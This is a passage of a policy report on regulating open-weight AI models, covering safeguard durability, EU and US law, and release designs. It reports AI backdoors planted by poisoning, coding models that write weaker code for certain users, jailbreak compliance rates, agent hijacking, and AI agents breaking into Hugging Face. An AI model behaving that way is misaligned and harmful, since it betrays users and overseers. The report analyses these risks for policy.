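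Installing security fixes may be the slowest part. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users received them. Software makers would therefore need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. Hospitals and local utilities with old equipment might need to disconnect some systems until they could replace them.

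Closed models would keep improving during the six months. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, the best closed model in July could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the best one could in January. Defenders with access to it would still have better tools than attackers using the open-weight model. But the newer model might also have crossed another capability threshold, and defenders would then have to prepare for a second set of attacks before they had dealt with the first.

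A group planning its repairs may not get the full six months, so it should assume about three, the shortest recent estimate from an independent source. The gap could also widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that limits on rented chips and stronger defences against distillation could put Chinese models nine months behind. A government's other controls therefore partly determine what is available elsewhere.

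A fixed expiry date in July would be a poor way to end the control, because the restriction would serve no purpose for its last three months if the open-weight model arrived in April, and would end too soon if the model arrived in October. Officials could instead start the control when a model crosses an absolute capability threshold, and lift it when a model they can't recall crosses the same threshold. They would need to test each leading open-weight model against it as the model appeared, which CAISI and AISI already do for hacking.

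## How obligations differ for open-weight and closed models

A government can lift a control on a closed model and reimpose it later, because the weights are still on the developer's servers. It cannot reimpose a control on an open-weight model once other people have downloaded the weights. Most tiered obligations assume that the developer keeps control of its model, so lawmakers have to decide what to require of developers that release their weights.

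### What release changes

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use, filter requests or withdraw the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that export controls then work only if applied at the right chokepoints.

Users of open-weight models gain much of what the developer gives up. A hospital can run the model on patient records without sending them to another company. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists control over deployment, data handling and operating costs among the benefits for businesses. Anyone with servers can also sell access to the model. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, argues in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

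Open weights also free users from depending on one supplier. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June 2026, Legion LegalTech lost the model its platform ran on. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. Its staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers.

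Researchers can also inspect open weights, but the weights don't come with the training data, and nobody can reliably find a hidden instruction by examining them. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents planted a "backdoor", a hidden weakness that an attacker can exploit later. There is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model. Ordinary testing does find some problems. In a June 2026 study that the Manhattan Institute also cites, the consulting firm Booz Allen found that three-quarters of the Chinese coding models it tested produced less secure code if the prompt identified the user as a US government employee.

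### How well safeguards survive

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. The filters are not part of the weights, so if someone else ran Fable 5 on their own computer, the classifier that Anthropic added to it would have no effect unless they chose to run it too. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can weaken them cheaply. Leaving material out of the training data is harder to undo, because somebody has to supply the missing knowledge.

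Releasing a model's weights removes its filters, but other safeguards can remain. An August 2026 article in Just Security describes opponents' fear that safeguards "evaporate" once weights are public, which overstates the loss. In a 2025 evaluation summarised by the Manhattan Institute, CAISI tested models with common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an outsider takes over an AI agent working for someone else. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted this at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

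Open-weight models differ a lot in how well their developers protect them. Jailbreak tests only try prompts, but someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model, so a low score is weak evidence that the model would withstand a determined attacker. The person running the model has no reason to remove protections against hijacking, because they want those to work. Publishing the weights therefore mainly weakens the safeguards that protect other people from the user.

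### Which duties an open-weight developer can meet

| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Yes | Yes, but the results can't change copies already downloaded |
| Documentation | Yes | Yes, though users may not see updates |
| Weight security | Yes | No |
| Misuse monitoring | Yes, for any trial users | Only from public signs of misuse |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Only for incidents it hears about |
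| Shutdown | Yes | Only for its own service |

Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model, and it should cover what the model could do after others modify it. Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 2 per cent of the time on their own, 3 per cent with the model behind its filters, and 12 per cent with the safeguards removed. A closed developer can argue that 3 per cent is the relevant figure, but an open-weight developer has to plan for something close to 12 per cent because users can remove the safeguards.

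The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), the voluntary code for meeting the AI Act's duties, reaches the same result without a separate rule for open models. Under the code, developers must consider their release strategy and use safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning. They must also update safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. An open-weight developer can revise its report, but people who have copied the model are under no obligation to read it.

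Under the code, a developer's duty to secure a model's weights ends when it publishes or securely deletes them. Until then, security is as important as it is for a closed model, because a thief who took the weights during testing would have them before anyone knew whether the model was safe to publish. The code also exempts a model from this duty if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model, which is a form of marginal-risk rule. It does not specify which capabilities count, so it is unclear whether the exemption would cover a model that is weaker overall but better at biology.

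The EU AI Office suggests monitoring methods that don't require access to users' prompts. Developers can collect feedback, pay people who report flaws, and watch software repositories, known malware and public forums. These methods might reveal widespread misuse but would probably miss a careful criminal.

The same ignorance limits incident reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a developer that never hears of an attack never has to report it. The bill partly compensates by letting members of the public, who would include companies that host the model, report incidents.

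The code commits developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks become unacceptable. An open-weight developer can only partly meet this commitment after release. It can delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face to do the same, but other copies will remain. If it signs the code and publishes a powerful model, it therefore needs a wide safety margin.

### The EU's open-source exemption

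The AI Act exempts developers of some open models from part of the paperwork. The exemption remained after this summer's amendments and appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Developers that qualify don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on their models. According to the European Commission, qualifying developers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

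The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains that published weights and technical information already provide a good deal of transparency, but don't necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright.

To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying.

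| Compatible with the exemption | Not compatible |
|---|---|
| Requiring credit, or the same licence terms for later versions | Allowing only research or non-commercial use |
| Checking users' identity for safety, without unfair discrimination by country | Forbidding users to pass the model on |
| Proportionate limits on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights | Requiring a separate licence for commercial use or above a certain number of users |
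| Selling optional support or premium versions | Selling support that users need to make the model work |
| Processing personal data strictly for the model's security | Offering the model only on the developer's own site, for payment or with paid advertisements |

The guidelines are slightly inconsistent about limits on use. One paragraph allows only terms about attribution and redistribution, while another permits safety-related restrictions. A developer that bans weapons work in its licence can probably rely on the latter, which is more specific.

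An open-weight model can fail to count as open-source under the EU's rules. If a company posts weights for research use only, it must write the full documentation, although the same weights could count as "published" under the EAR if anyone may download and share them. Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to meet the EU's licence conditions. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81 per cent of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters, compared with 29 per cent of American ones, use Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which allow almost any use.

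The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The worked model, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would get no relief even under an Apache licence, unless its developer rebutted the presumption. A distilled version trained with 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP would qualify unless the Commission designated it as having systemic risk. The exemption has this limit because publishing a model's architecture can replace some of the documents that describe it, but not a test of whether the model helps people make weapons.

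Developers outside the EU can also avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU market. The Commission then treats whoever builds the model into a product sold there as the model's provider. If a Chinese developer did this with the model in the worked example, a small Dutch software company that used it in a product could take on duties meant for the developer, including testing a model it knew little about.

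### Why export control takes the opposite approach

The EU's relief for open-weight models excludes the most powerful ones, whereas the EAR generally exempt published items however powerful they are. ECCN 4E091 likewise exempted published model weights. China's draft is less generous, since it would require an automatic licence for a first open release.

The two laws treat open-weight models differently mostly because they have different purposes. An export licence can't keep an item from certain buyers once it is public, but a developer can still evaluate a model and report incidents after publishing it, so the AI Act can still require both. If a control list covered the model in the worked example, its American developer could avoid the licence requirement by posting the weights, but this would not reduce its duties in the EU.

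### Open releases under American law

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists developers' duties under California, New York and Illinois law. These duties depend on training compute and revenue, not on whether the developer releases the model's weights. A developer that trains an open-weight model with more than 10^26 operations would therefore have to publish a release report and report incidents, just as a closed-model developer would. The laws probably cover very few open-weight models, because Chinese companies make most of the leading ones and no released Chinese model is estimated to have reached 10^26 operations.

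The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open weights either. Its text, from the US House of Representatives, defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. A developer that sells access to a model and later publishes the weights would have to publish a second report if the release calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk, because the bill gives such a release as an example of a "substantial modification". The security provision covers only "nonpublic" weights, much like the EU code.

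The bill lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident but doesn't define the phrase. Read literally, the phrase could cover every open release. Congress presumably meant models that escape from their developers, and a short definition would make that clear.

Emergency orders would work much better before an open release than after it. They bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A US company that had already downloaded the weights and has no dealings with the developer appears to be outside the order. Orders cover fine-tuned versions of the model only when someone bound by the order has them.

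According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. Commerce could not send another letter like the one to Anthropic for that reason. The government could still act against models below 10^26 operations, or for other reasons such as stolen technology.

### The American dispute over open weights

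In July 2024, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, advised the government not to restrict open models for the time being. According to The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*, NTIA thought there was too little evidence to justify restrictions and that a ban would stop researchers and officials from learning more. It wanted a continuing programme to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it, possibly by limiting access to some weights later. The advice was about 2024 models, so it doesn't settle how to treat those of 2026.

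The argument intensified when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and improperly distilling American models. Some officials considered restricting open-weight models, and industry objected in two letters.

On 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned in a letter that losing access to open models would raise American start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept their access. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others wrote in another letter that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". JP Schnapper-Casteras quotes both letters in an article for the Atlantic Council. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports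 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models.

The letters are better evidence of how companies use open models than of what restrictions would do. Y Combinator's group cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders in its network used open-weight models in their products, but the survey doesn't show how many could switch to an American model. Many signatories also profit from open models. On the other side, The Decoder cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices.

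According to the same report, the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to a blanket ban. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a start-up's improved version of one, or a derivative hosted in Europe. These situations are common. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 151,000 derivatives on Hugging Face.

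A ban inside the United States would do little to stop foreign attackers, who could download the model anyway. It makes more sense as protection against insecure code, hidden backdoors or dependence on a foreign supplier, but limits on sensitive uses would address those risks more precisely. Two House committee chairmen proposed such limits in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They want to keep Chinese models out of government systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

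By mid-November the administration had not restricted any Chinese AI company over its models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a reprint of a Reuters report, describes a milder idea of requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The requirement would apply to Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

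### The August 2026 testing decision

On 4 August, White House officials told leading American developers that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to testing under the framework called for by Executive Order 14409, according to unnamed people quoted in a Bloomberg report. The report, reprinted in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, describes an exemption for open-weight models in general, but does not make clear whether an American open-weight developer could still volunteer for testing.

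The decision had a limited effect because the programme is voluntary, and a Chinese company had little reason to give an unreleased model to the NSA. American officials can also download an open model and test it without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 soon after its release.

But testing after release can only warn people, so the exemption is hard to justify on grounds of risk. CAISI and AISI reported on Kimi K3 in July, before its planned open release, which shows that a Chinese model can be tested early.

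Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. The point about obsolescence is an argument against detailed rules more than against testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these reviews because it competes with cheap open models, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

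### Five designs for open models

Suppose the developer of the example model wants to publish its weights. With its safeguards off, the model scores 50 on a test of hacking ability, and the law requires strong safeguards at scores of 60 or above.

With equal thresholds, a developer could publish a model's weights without added obligations if a closed competitor with the same score could sell access without them. The best argument for this design is that developers can't escape a duty by changing how they release a model. An August article in Tech Policy Press argues for reviewing both open-weight and closed models, and points out that fine-tuning can remove safety features from closed models too.

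The same threshold can affect open-weight and closed developers differently. If a model scored 65, a closed developer could add filters and identity checks, while an open-weight developer would have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. The main objection is that someone may fine-tune an open-weight model from 50 to 60 after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

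A **lower threshold for open release**, say 45, would leave room for such improvements. The worked model would be over the limit, and its developer would have to keep it closed or prove that publication was safe. This is the most cautious design, which makes sense because a mistaken release is permanent. But it also discourages open release, which gives users the most independence. If foreign developers have already published models that score 50, the lower threshold would disadvantage American users and protect almost nobody. Officials would also struggle to justify choosing 45 over 40 or 55.

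Staged release lets the developer find problems while it can still withdraw the model. It might offer the model in the worked example through an app for three months, then give the weights to 200 approved researchers, and publish them only if neither group found a serious danger. The EU code lists delayed publication of weights as a possible safeguard. The FRONTIER Act would make the researcher stage easier, because sharing a model mainly for evaluation wouldn't count as deployment.

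The app stage can show how people misuse the model with prompts, but not what they could do by retraining it. Only the researchers could test that, and each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of a leak like that of Meta's first Llama model. Keeping the weights on a secure server, where researchers can fine-tune but not download them, would reduce this risk.

The Manhattan Institute proposes **scheduled release after independent evaluation**. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. If the developer of the worked model joined, it might sell access from January and publish the weights in July.

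The strongest argument for a promised schedule is that developers could plan around American releases, which are now irregular, and would have less reason to choose Chinese models. But the institute admits that the models have to be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It argues that a range of models meets these conditions, "even if it is narrow". Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly three to eight months. Models released later than that will struggle to compete, while releasing them earlier may give attackers something new. A promised schedule could also put pressure on evaluators to pass a model on time. Laboratories that didn't want the antitrust protection could stay out.

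Lawmakers could instead put **duties on hosts and users**. This would suit the worked model fairly well because it is so large. Its weights take up five terabytes, so holding them requires at least 63 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 16 if each parameter is compressed from two bytes to half a byte. Most people would have to rent that hardware or use a company that hosts the model. The host could check customers' identities, watch for misuse and close accounts, as a closed developer does. These duties could also apply to Chinese models on American servers, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate companies that deploy models and people who use them.

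Criminals could avoid hosts' checks by using a host in another country, or by distilling the model into one small enough for a desktop computer. Sixteen H100s are only about 2 per cent of the limit in the November rule on rented chips, so duties on hosts would need a much lower threshold and would cover many more customers. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check users' identities and so destroy open access. Checks by hosts are less intrusive, because anyone could still download the weights and run them on their own machines. This would preserve privacy for a hospital with its own servers, but it would also let a well-funded attacker avoid the checks.
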